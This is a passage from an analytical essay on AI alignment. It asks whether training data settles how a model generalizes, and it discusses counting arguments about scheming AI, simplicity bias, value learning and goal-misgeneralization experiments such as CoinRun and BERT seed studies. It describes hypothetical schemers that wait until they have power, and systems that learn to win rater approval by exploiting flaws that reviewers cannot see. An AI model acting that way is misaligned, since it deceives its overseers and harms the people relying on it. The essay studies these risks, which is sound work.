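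The bank's system presents the same difficulty. If we count functions, three of the four that fit are rivals, so the chance of a rival is 3/4. If we count only the two rules that explain the reviewers' verdicts, "what is good" and "what a human rater would approve", the chance is 1/2. With 20 uncheckable cases, the first chance rises almost to 1 and the second stays at 1/2. We can't tell from the reviewers' record whether to count functions or rules.

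Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is invalid, and they put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't establish such a low figure, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but Belrose and Pope also rely on separate claims about what neural networks tend to learn.

### Carlsmith's reply

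In his report, Carlsmith distinguishes the strict counting argument from a looser one that he finds more persuasive. In the looser version, he argues only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some further reason to expect otherwise. Belrose and Pope think this version fails for the same reason as the strict one, since researchers could have made the same argument about overfitting and would have been wrong.

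Carlsmith replied that taking overfitting seriously would have been reasonable before there was any evidence. He imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. We then learn that Bob played golf on another day, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think we learn much from this mistake about where Bob ate. Similarly, we may learn little about whether networks scheme from finding that they don't usually overfit.

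He also thinks Belrose and Pope need to explain why spreading our confidence over many possibilities often seems sensible. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and we have no other clues, we would not give any particular resident a 50 percent chance of being guilty, even though the town, unlike a die, was not designed to make each outcome equally likely.

The reply is a convincing defense of keeping an open mind, but it doesn't support any particular probability. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about training would quickly outweigh any count. To use the lack of overfitting as such evidence, someone would have to identify a property shared by the networks that training produces, and then show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith suggests that the property might be simplicity, in which case we would need to know whether schemers are simpler than other systems.

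The approval rule is as orderly as the intended function, so the evidence against overfitting doesn't count against it.

### What good test results leave open

The addition example also shows why we can't tell from good results on new problems which extension a network has learned. Suppose the answers to the 992 problems came from a calculator that shows only the last five digits of a sum. The sum of two four-digit numbers never has more than five digits, so the calculator shows the correct sum for all 100 million pairs. For 60,000 + 70,000, however, it shows 30,000 instead of 130,000. A network with a perfect score on every four-digit problem could have learned either addition or the calculator's function.

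A test on new problems therefore rules out nearly all of the 10^430,096,561 functions in the count, but it does not exclude a rule that changes only outside the range of the test. For the bank's system, that range is the cases that can be checked.

Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way people want, because otherwise it would have no economic value. Deep learning's economic value is good evidence of this bias in cases where customers can see whether a system worked. But customers who can't tell a good program from one that only looks good will pay for either. Even where people can see the result, training sometimes produces an unintended rule. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right instead of to collect the coin.

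### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, answered Belrose and Pope by defending a corrected argument that counts programs instead of functions. Many programs can compute the same function, and a simple function leaves more room for variation. Suppose every program fills exactly 1,000 bits and addition takes 300 of them. The other 700 bits can hold anything that doesn't affect the output, so at least 2^700 programs add correctly. A function that memorizes the training problems and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere might take 900 bits, which leaves room for 2^100 variations. If every program has the same weight, addition has 2^600 times as much weight as this function.

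The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. In a neural network, the parameters explain which function the network computes. Even someone who accepts Huemer's restricted principle should therefore spread the probability evenly over parameter settings, which makes each function's probability depend on how many settings produce it.

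A tiny network shows how uneven the result can be. Let T be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be 1 if it saves money and 0 if it doesn't. The network approves the program if

w₁T + w₂M + b > 0,

where each of the parameters w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1. This gives 27 settings. Suppose reviewers have rejected a program that neither passes its tests nor saves money, and one that passes its tests but saves nothing. Fifteen settings agree with both verdicts, and they produce four functions.

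| What the function approves | Verdict if M = 1, T = 0 | Verdict if M = 1, T = 1 | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | 12 |
| Every program that saves money | yes | yes | 1 |
| Programs that save money and pass their tests | no | yes | 1 |
| Programs that save money and fail their tests | yes | no | 1 |

If we count functions, each has a probability of 1/4. If we count settings, the function that approves nothing has a probability of 12/15, and each of the others has 1/15. The reviewers presumably want programs that save money and pass their tests, so counting settings reduces the probability of the intended function from 1/4 to 1/15. The uneven weighting that protects real networks from overfitting can also make the function people want less likely.

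Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that real networks have a similar imbalance. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function that the network then computes. When they chose the parameters of untrained networks at random, simple functions of yes/no inputs came up far more often than complex ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes the differences in probability as orders of magnitude, and adds that if the correct function is simple, random guessing may take relatively few tries to find parameters that fit the training data.

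Developers find parameters by gradient descent rather than by guessing. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error, and it may reach some functions more easily than their share of the parameter settings would suggest. The other known effects often favor simpler functions too. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work from 2019 in which networks learned an approximately linear function first and more complex ones later. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that keeping a network's parameters small also strongly favors functions with short programs.

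### The simplicity-bias bound

The mathematics behind this bias comes from the theory of random programs. Suppose a computer runs a program whose bits are coin tosses. A particular program of n bits has probability 2^(−n), so the shortest program for an output x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the probability of x, where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of that program. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) sets out the coding theorem, which states that the total probability of x, including all the longer programs, is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)).

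Kamaludin Dingle, Ard Louis and colleagues extended the idea to many other processes that turn random inputs into outputs. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) gives a recent statement of their result. When someone picks inputs at random, the probability of an output f satisfies

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(f) − b).

Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which nobody can compute exactly. Researchers often estimate it by measuring how far a compression program can shrink a description of f. The constants a and b depend on the process but not on f, and a is positive. The symbol ≲ means the bound holds approximately. In a neural network, the inputs are the parameter settings and the outputs are the functions the network computes.

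The 2026 paper tests the bound on shapes that assemble themselves from squares or cubes by randomly chosen rules. On all three measures of complexity, the probability of the most common shape at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased. For neural networks, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis list several conditions under which the bias should appear. For example, the map must be nonlinear and simple compared with the functions it produces. They consider one of these conditions poorly understood and leave open exactly when it holds.

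The bound explains why date-limited rivals need not be likely as a group, even if there are infinitely many. Suppose a is 1 and a rival consists of the intended function plus an instruction to reverse every verdict from a certain date. Picking out one of a million dates takes about 20 bits, and the instruction might take another 10. If each function's probability is close to its bound, each rival is about 2^30, or a billion, times less probable than the intended function. All million rivals together have about a thousandth of its probability. Adding more dates doesn't raise this total much, because later dates need longer descriptions.

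This undermines step 5 of Arvan's argument to the extent that the step depends on functions that change at arbitrary dates. A schemer that waits until it has power is different, because it might decide when to act by reasoning about its situation rather than by storing a date.

### Ten bits in either direction

The approval rule doesn't need a list of exceptions either, so its probability depends on how complex it is compared with the intended function. Suppose both functions have probabilities close to the bound, a is 1, and their complexities differ by ten bits. The constant b cancels, and the simpler function is

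2^10 = 1,024

times as probable as the other. Ten bits is tiny next to a value function that might take millions of bits to describe. With a equal to 0.5, the odds would be 32 to 1.

More checks don't change these odds, because both functions pass every check. If we choose at random among the parameter settings that fit the record, the chance of getting the intended function rather than the approval rule is about 99.9 percent if the intended function is ten bits simpler, and about 0.1 percent if the approval rule is ten bits simpler.

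Researchers don't know which of the two functions is simpler for a network, and they can't find out from the bound. In the earlier example, which function was shorter depended on whether the language had a built-in instruction for flaws or for what reviewers notice. A compression program can only estimate complexity, so an error of more than ten bits would be unsurprising for functions this large. The bound is also only an upper limit on probability, so it rules out complex functions being common but allows some simple ones to be rare. Dingle and colleagues expect functions close to the bound to account for most of the total probability, but this doesn't guarantee that either of these two functions is close to it.

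*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) argues that networks generalize well because their preference for simplicity matches the structure of real data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which discusses this work, warns that every method of prediction favors hypotheses that are short in some language. We therefore still have to find out which functions count as simple for a network.

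Developers can also change this preference for simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* cites networks whose designers chose components that favor complex functions. It also cites a 2026 result that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are so biased toward simple functions that they fail to learn the correct function from some specially constructed noisy data.

A function that seems simple to a programmer may not be simple for a transformer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) studies functions whose output, on every input, can be changed by altering a single symbol. It proves that, for sufficiently long inputs, a transformer with random parameters has zero probability of computing such a function. One example is the function that returns the first symbol of its input. A programmer can write this in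 a few characters, but the paper predicts that transformers effectively can't learn it.

Belrose and Pope use a related tendency as evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. The same tendency would also make a rival whose outputs change abruptly on a certain date less likely.

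However, the same tendency might favor the approval rule. Changing one character in a million lines of code can open a security hole that no reviewer would notice. The intended verdict changes from yes to no but the reviewers still approve, so in such cases approval is less sensitive to small changes than goodness is. Applying the theorem here is speculative, because it concerns yes/no functions and random parameters, whereas a reward model starts from a network that has already learned a great deal from human writing.

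## Whether human values have a structure that settles unchecked cases

Comparing the intended function with the approval rule makes sense only if the reviewers' intentions extend to uncheckable cases. The bank's reviewers gave verdicts on three small changes and never formed a view about the hole in Encryption, so something else about them must make "no" the verdict they intended. If human values have enough structure, it could determine such verdicts, and a learner might be able to infer them from the checked cases.

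### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, whose work on rules Arvan cites alongside Goodman's, asked what makes one way of extending a rule the intended one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the example from his *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic then claims that this person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

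x quus y = x + y if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. If the person meant quus, the correct answer to the new question is 5.

Goodman asked which hypothesis the evidence supports. Kripke's skeptic allows unlimited evidence, including every fact about the person's mind and past behavior, and asks which of these facts makes it true that the person meant plus. The person might mention a rule they learned at school, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the total. But they have only counted small heaps, so the skeptic can give "count" an equally odd meaning for large ones. Kripke also rejects mental images, a special feeling of meaning plus, and the simplicity of plus as answers. Simplicity could help someone guess what the person meant, but it would not make the guess true. David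 Lewis thought it could, because in his view adding is a more natural way to go on than quadding.

A skeptic could likewise claim that the bank's reviewers had the approve-both rival in mind all along. Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable" and looks for a way to avoid it. The argument isn't specific to values, so anyone who accepts it must also accept that a calculator that gives 5 for 68 + 57 is no worse than one that gives 125.

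### What a person would say on meeting the case

The most discussed reply, called the dispositional account, is that the person meant plus because they would answer 125 if asked. De Font-Reaulx also defines value dispositionally, as how a person would judge an outcome if they encountered it.

The account has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what he means, he means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and he never makes a mistake. Likewise, if a lenient reviewer's dispositions determine what the reviewer values, the approval rule is the intended function by definition.

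In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers that people give in normal situations, when nothing interferes with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't exclude someone who means quus but reliably gives sums by mistake. In the bank example, the proposal would discount a hungover reviewer's verdicts, but an alert reviewer also approves Encryption, because the hole is too obscure to notice.

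The definition in Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* does better here because it appeals to ideal conditions. For the bank, those conditions must at least include knowing about the hole, which doesn't require a reviewer to hold millions of lines of code in mind. A reviewer who learned that thieves would empty customers' accounts through Encryption would reject it, which is a good reason to think "no" is the intended verdict.

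Cases involving numbers so long that a person would die before finishing reading them may be harder to settle. Simon Blackburn suggests that people can still have dispositions about such numbers, just as a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would never survive the journey. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same kind of object there, whereas a person who could add those numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe. If Boghossian is right, dispositions don't determine whether someone means plus or a function that differs from it only for numbers of that size.

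Encryption is more like the glass, because the reviewer needs only one more piece of information. A plan to reorganize a country's economy over a century may be more like the enormous numbers. Any summary short enough to read would leave out something that matters to the reader, and the same person might reach opposite verdicts after reading two accurate summaries, in which case there may be no intended verdict.

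Suppose this were true of Routing, perhaps because it makes payments faster but less private and the reviewers' values don't determine whether speed or privacy matters more. The intended function and the reject-both rival differ only on Routing. Since they both reject Encryption, each would match everything the reviewers meant. The other two functions would still be wrong, because they approve Encryption. A gap in people's values therefore reduces the number of rivals without making every extension acceptable.

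So a system that adopts Routing also acts on a preference that came from its training, not from the reviewers. Developers could have the system ask people to decide instead, but those people would be forming a new value rather than reporting one they already had.

Some philosophers hold that meaning something by a word is a basic fact that needs no explanation in other terms. This view may answer Kripke, but it gives a learner nothing to measure.

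### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx argues that a learner can work out many of the missing verdicts because people value most things for what they lead to. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from values nearly everyone has, such as health, and from the fact that scorpions can hurt people.

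His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. An observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and then that she values not having the flu. Someone who already knows that she wants to avoid the flu and thinks the vaccine works can reason the other way and predict that she will get the shot. De Font-Reaulx gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ).

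Here r(o) is the value the person places on o for its own sake, and x₁ to xₙ are other outcomes that o makes more or less likely. The impact of o on an outcome x simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)],

where P(x | o) is how probable the person thinks x would be if o happened. These probabilities have to describe what o would cause, not just what tends to accompany it.

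Suppose Miriam gives the flu a value of −100 and avoiding it a value of 0. She thinks the vaccine would reduce her risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, and she slightly dislikes the injection, so r(o) is −1. The impact is (0.02 − 0.10) × (−100) = 8, and being vaccinated is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to her. If she learns that she is immune, she no longer expects the vaccine to change her risk, so the impact falls to 0 and being vaccinated is worth −1. A system that had recorded only that she values being vaccinated at 7 would still book her an appointment.

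The formula also shows how the approval rule and the intended function can come from the same values. Suppose the bank's reviewers give a major theft a value of −1,000. They believe that adopting Encryption would reduce the chance of one from 3 percent to 1 percent, so they value adopting it at (0.01 − 0.03) × (−1,000) = +20. If the hole actually raises the chance to 40 percent, the same calculation gives (0.40 − 0.03) × (−1,000) = −370. The two results differ only in the probabilities. A system that knew about the hole could reach the intended verdict by combining the reviewers' values with its own more accurate probabilities. Its designers would still have to choose this method, but they could choose it once for all cases.

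De Font-Reaulx thinks his approach also covers unprecedented catastrophes, because they would destroy things that people clearly value. He cites a large body of neuroscience that explains motivation as the calculation of expected value. This research supports the claim that people reason from ends to means, but a learner can't determine from it what all the ends are.

### Two people who agree on every checked case

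Nora and Omar have the same beliefs about what causes what, reason from ends to means in the same way, and have given the same score to every case anyone has checked with them. A company then invents a pill that prevents grief. Both think it would lower the chance of months of severe grief after a death from 80 percent to 20 percent, and both give such grief a value of −50. They also think it would raise the chance that the bereaved person feels no loss at all from 0 to 60 percent. Nora doesn't mind this in itself. Omar thinks it is bad for someone to feel nothing when a person they loved dies, and gives it a value of −100.

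| | Less severe grief | Feeling no loss | Value of the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | (0.2 − 0.8) × (−50) = +30 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | +30 |
| Omar | (0.2 − 0.8) × (−50) = +30 | 0.6 × (−100) = −60 | −30 |

None of the checked cases showed this difference, because none of them changed the probability that someone would feel no loss. The first bracket in the formula was 0 for that outcome in every case, so the second bracket could have had any value. The same is true of any outcome that people have not judged directly and whose probability no checked case changes.

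De Font-Reaulx could reply that Omar's verdict follows from the value he and Nora both place on love. But the formula covers only causes and effects, and Omar thinks that grief is part of loving someone, not that the pill causes people to love each other less.

Developers could discover this difference by asking, because Nora and Omar can both imagine the pill. But developers can't ask about outcomes that nobody has thought of or that people can't understand. A learner could assume that people care about something for its own sake only if they have already shown that they do. This simple assumption would be right about Nora but wrong about Omar.

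Instrumental structure therefore lets a learner work out many verdicts if it knows what people value for its own sake, and the list of those values may be short. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an informal post, argues that evolution could shape human motivation only through a small number of channels. It uses a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many demonstrations are enough for a system to learn someone's values. For behavior that plays out over about 100 steps, the formula gives roughly 20 billion demonstrations if values depend on 1,000 features, and about 200 times fewer if they depend on ten. The post concludes that complex values would be practically impossible to learn, but the formula doesn't support this conclusion, because fewer demonstrations than it gives might also be enough.

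A commenter on the post raises a different objection, that goodness isn't shown to be simple by the finding that a single direction in a language model's internal activity can track how good or bad something is. That direction relies on everything else the model has learned. A model might also have a single direction for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number.

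### Whether moral terms follow a pattern in the facts

A learner that sees only descriptions of cases and people's verdicts on them has to find something in the descriptions that the good cases share. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell argued that there may be no such shared feature. His argument builds on the same passages in Wittgenstein that Kripke discusses. Suppose an outsider who doesn't share our concern about cruelty receives a long list of cruel acts, described without moral words. McDowell thinks the outsider might not know how to continue the list, because the acts look alike only to someone who at least understands the point of calling them cruel.

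Philosophers call this view shapelessness. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines it as the claim that the actions to which a moral term correctly applies share no natural feature.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, disagree. They point out that descriptive facts alone can reverse a moral judgment more than once. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life and decide it was right, but return to our first verdict when we find out that many more people died as a result. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right actions had nothing in common that descriptions could capture, it is hard to see what people could have learned from the examples.

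Tsu discusses another of their objections, that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that two things must differ in some way if a word applies to one and not the other. He thinks shapelessness can survive this objection, at least in a limited form.

The platitude alone helps a learner very little. Each of the 32 functions in the bank example gives different verdicts only to proposals that differ, so all 32 satisfy it, including the ones with no pattern. The argument about learning is more useful because it requires a pattern that someone can learn from examples. People don't have to be able to state this pattern. Most people recognize faces without being able to say how, and neural networks can learn to recognize them too.

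If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a learner with enough varied examples and a suitable inductive bias could find the pattern in what is good without caring about what people care about. But the approval rule follows a pattern too, and the learner might find that one instead. Descriptions can also be incomplete. In the promise example, a rater who hears only the first two facts gives the wrong verdict, and a learner given the same two facts lacks the information to correct it.

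If McDowell is right, a learner could match every checked verdict and still group new cases by similarities that don't matter to anyone. Longer neutral descriptions wouldn't help, because they can't show what unites the cases. However, language models also learn from the many texts in which people call things cruel, explain why and argue about it. A model might learn from these to group cases as people do, or it might learn only to predict what people will call cruel, which would be a version of the approval rule.

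Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain both shapelessness and the observations that motivate it. If so, values may not be unusual in being shapeless, and a learner should find "cruel" hard for the same reasons that it finds some ordinary words hard. Machine learning's successes with ordinary words would then be some evidence about moral ones. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, examines words such as "cruel" and "kind", which seem to describe and evaluate at once. She argues that anyone who thinks the description and evaluation are inseparable has to accept shapelessness, and with it the view that what counts in favor of an action in one situation may count against it in another.

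That last view conflicts with an assumption behind the short tests of Brown and colleagues, that each feature has a fixed weight. If a program saves money by quietly overcharging customers, for example, the savings may count against it. A robot that learned a weight of +1 for savings from ordinary programs would then get the sign wrong for this one, and two questions about ordinary programs would not reveal the mistake.

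### How people extend moral rules from a few examples

Children hear about relatively few violations of any given rule, yet they end up applying it to new cases much as adults do. Shaun Nichols and colleagues explained part of this in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) as good statistical reasoning. Suppose every violation a child hears about involves someone dropping litter. The rule could be a narrow one that forbids dropping litter, or a wide one that also requires people to pick up litter others have dropped. Under the wide rule, some of the examples would probably involve people who had walked past litter, so the lack of such examples is evidence for the narrow rule.

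The calculation uses what psychologists call the size principle. If a rule covers N kinds of violation and each example is a random draw from them, the probability of any particular n examples is (1/N)ⁿ. Suppose the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of violation and the wide rule covers those and 10 more. Three examples that fit both rules have a probability of 1/1,000 under the narrow rule and 1/8,000 under the wide one. If the child started with no preference between the rules, the odds are now 8 to 1 for the narrow rule. Adults drew similar inferences in experiments with made-up rules. They read the rule narrowly when every example was something a person had done, and more widely when some examples were things a person had allowed.

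The same reasoning can mislead a learner that is wrong about how people chose the examples. Suppose reviewers don't care how long a program is but can check only short ones, and half of all sound programs are short enough. If they approve ten programs, all ten will be short. A learner that treats these as a random sample of good programs will favor "short and sound" over "sound" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, and will then reject Routing.

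The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks people are born with much of what they need to make moral judgments. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he compares moral judgment to grammar, which Noam Chomsky argued children could not learn from the speech they hear without innate knowledge. Most people think it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but wrong to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Each action kills one person and saves five. Mikhail explains the different judgments with unconscious rules that represent an action in terms of its causes, aims and side effects. The man's death on the bridge is a means of saving the five, whereas the death on the track is a side effect. People apply this distinction to stories they have never heard, often without being able to state it.

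Nichols and colleagues doubt that such rules have to be innate. But both accounts imply that people agree about new cases because they bring similar expectations to the examples. A network without these expectations could learn from the same verdicts that killing is wrong when it happens on a bridge.

### Representations that resemble people's

One way to give a machine similar expectations is to have it judge the similarity of cases as people do. Suppose a learner is given people's scores for two actions, 10 for stealing a quarter and 80 for buying a coffee. It predicts the score of a new action, refusing to pay a taxi driver, by averaging the two scores, weighted by similarity. A learner that compares meanings might give stealing a weight of 0.9 and buying coffee 0.1, and so predict 17. A learner that compares sentence lengths might use weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and so predict 66. Both learners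 match the two checked scores but disagree about the taxi.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions. They had 200 people rate how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 score the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, such as morality, honesty and fairness. They also got similarity ratings from 20 language models, either by asking the model or by comparing the numbers it uses to represent each description. A simple learning program used one model's ratings to generalize from some actions to others. Over 1,000 rounds, it chose among 25 of the actions and received scores based on the human ones. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

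Wynn and colleagues measured how human-like a model was by the rank correlation between its similarity ratings and people's. A value of 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The models ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. The table shows how closely this measure tracked the average human score of the actions the program chose from the unseen 25. The last column uses only pairs of one learned action and one unseen action.

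| Scale | Correlation using all pairs | Correlation using learned–unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

The correlations in the last column are higher, as the researchers had predicted mathematically, because those similarities determine which known scores carry over to a new action. The researchers suspect that difficulty is an exception because it depends on each person's abilities.

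A control experiment replaced the models' ratings with similarity in length. For morality, the program that used people's similarity ratings chose unseen actions with an average score of 71, and about 18 in 1,000 choices scored below 50. With similarity in length, the average was 52, and about 438 in 1,000 choices scored below 50. Wynn and colleagues also shifted each model's ratings gradually toward people's, and the results improved for every model. This is better evidence than the correlations that similarity ratings make the difference, because there were only 20 models and they differ in many other ways.

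The effect was much weaker when nine large language models chose the actions themselves, and the correlation with average score was only 0.1. Most of these models took fewer than one immoral action on average, so there was little room for improvement. The study also used a narrow set of actions, and all the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

People could judge all 50 actions, so these results concern checkable cases. Human-like similarity may be a disadvantage in uncheckable ones. Suppose one of two versions of a payment system has a security hole that no reviewer can find. People would rate the two versions as equally similar to everything else, so a program that extends verdicts using only those ratings must give both the same score. To tell them apart, a learner needs to notice differences that people miss and still judge their importance as people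 would.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) later examined similarity inside the models that were learning the values. The researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and trained copies of four language models on one value at a time, using either preferred and rejected responses or example responses alone. They then tested each copy on scenarios where it had to choose between two actions that served different values.

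Their measure compares a model's score for one value before and after training on another. If the score for honesty rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after training on kindness, the model has closed half of the gap to a perfect score, so the effect is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If it falls to 0.3, the effect is (0.3 − 0.6)/0.6 = −0.5. Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from how similar the two values were before training. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared a model's internal activity when it followed or violated each value, and reached 0.45. No measure of this type could have exceeded about 0.89.

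Two values that look unrelated can therefore change together in training. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Their method predicts part of how a model will extend a value, but not whether people would endorse the result. A language model graded all the scenarios, so the predictions have been tested only where a grader could tell which value an action served.

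## Experiments in which models fit the same data and then differ

Liu and colleagues could test their predictions because a grader knew which value each action served. Researchers can use the same kind of knowledge to find out how a model generalizes when several rules fit its training data. They pick a task with known answers, train a model on some of the cases, and withhold the answers to others. If the intended rule and a rival give different answers on the withheld cases, the model's behavior there shows which rule it follows, or at least which it is closer to.

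At the bank, an engineer could plant a security hole that the other reviewers don't know about, keep the correct verdict out of the training data, and see whether the system approves the program.

Some experimenters identify the rule that a trained model follows. Others train many models on the same data and change only the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters, the order of the examples and other random details. If those models give different answers on the withheld cases, the data and the training method together did not determine the answers.

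### An agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

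"Go to the wall" also fits the training levels. To test it, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" describes its behavior better. The system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and they were about the same there whether or not a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different rivals from the same rewards.

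In another of their experiments, an agent behaved as if it had confused means with ends. It got points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

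In a third game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nobody had specified whether the color or the shape mattered, so the experimenters would have to decide which they had meant before they could call this a mistake.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere. Variation was less effective in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying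 on its location.

Developers could supply the varied levels because they could see where the coin was. The bank could likewise train its system on correctly labeled programs with planted holes, but it would include only holes that someone knew how to make.

A success rate alone may not show whether an agent has learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and continued past it. Its slightly higher success rate could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

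### A hundred copies of BERT

The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments made the same choice whatever the random seed, but with language models the seed can matter a great deal. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same version of BERT and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of a small classifier on top of BERT.

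All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new examples of the ordinary kind. A model can do well on such examples by answering "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. In every row of the table, the second sentence does not follow from the first. A copy that guessed would score 50 percent.

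| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
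| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A developer who trained one copy and saw it score 84 percent on the ordinary test could not have known from that score whether it would get two thirds of the sentences in the first row right or none of them.

Some variation between seeds is only sampling noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained a BERT model of the same size 1,000 times on another task. Scores on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar examples was 0.21. Sampling noise can't explain the 17-point standard deviation in the first row of the table, though. If each copy had the same 19 percent chance of getting each sentence right, scores would vary that much only on a test of about five sentences,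 and the real test was far larger.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 copies. The copies that did relatively well on these sentences and the copies that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings with low error on the training task. The settings between the basins have higher error. Gradient descent tends to stay within a basin, so more training on the same examples would probably not move a copy from the shortcut to the better rule.

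### Underspecification

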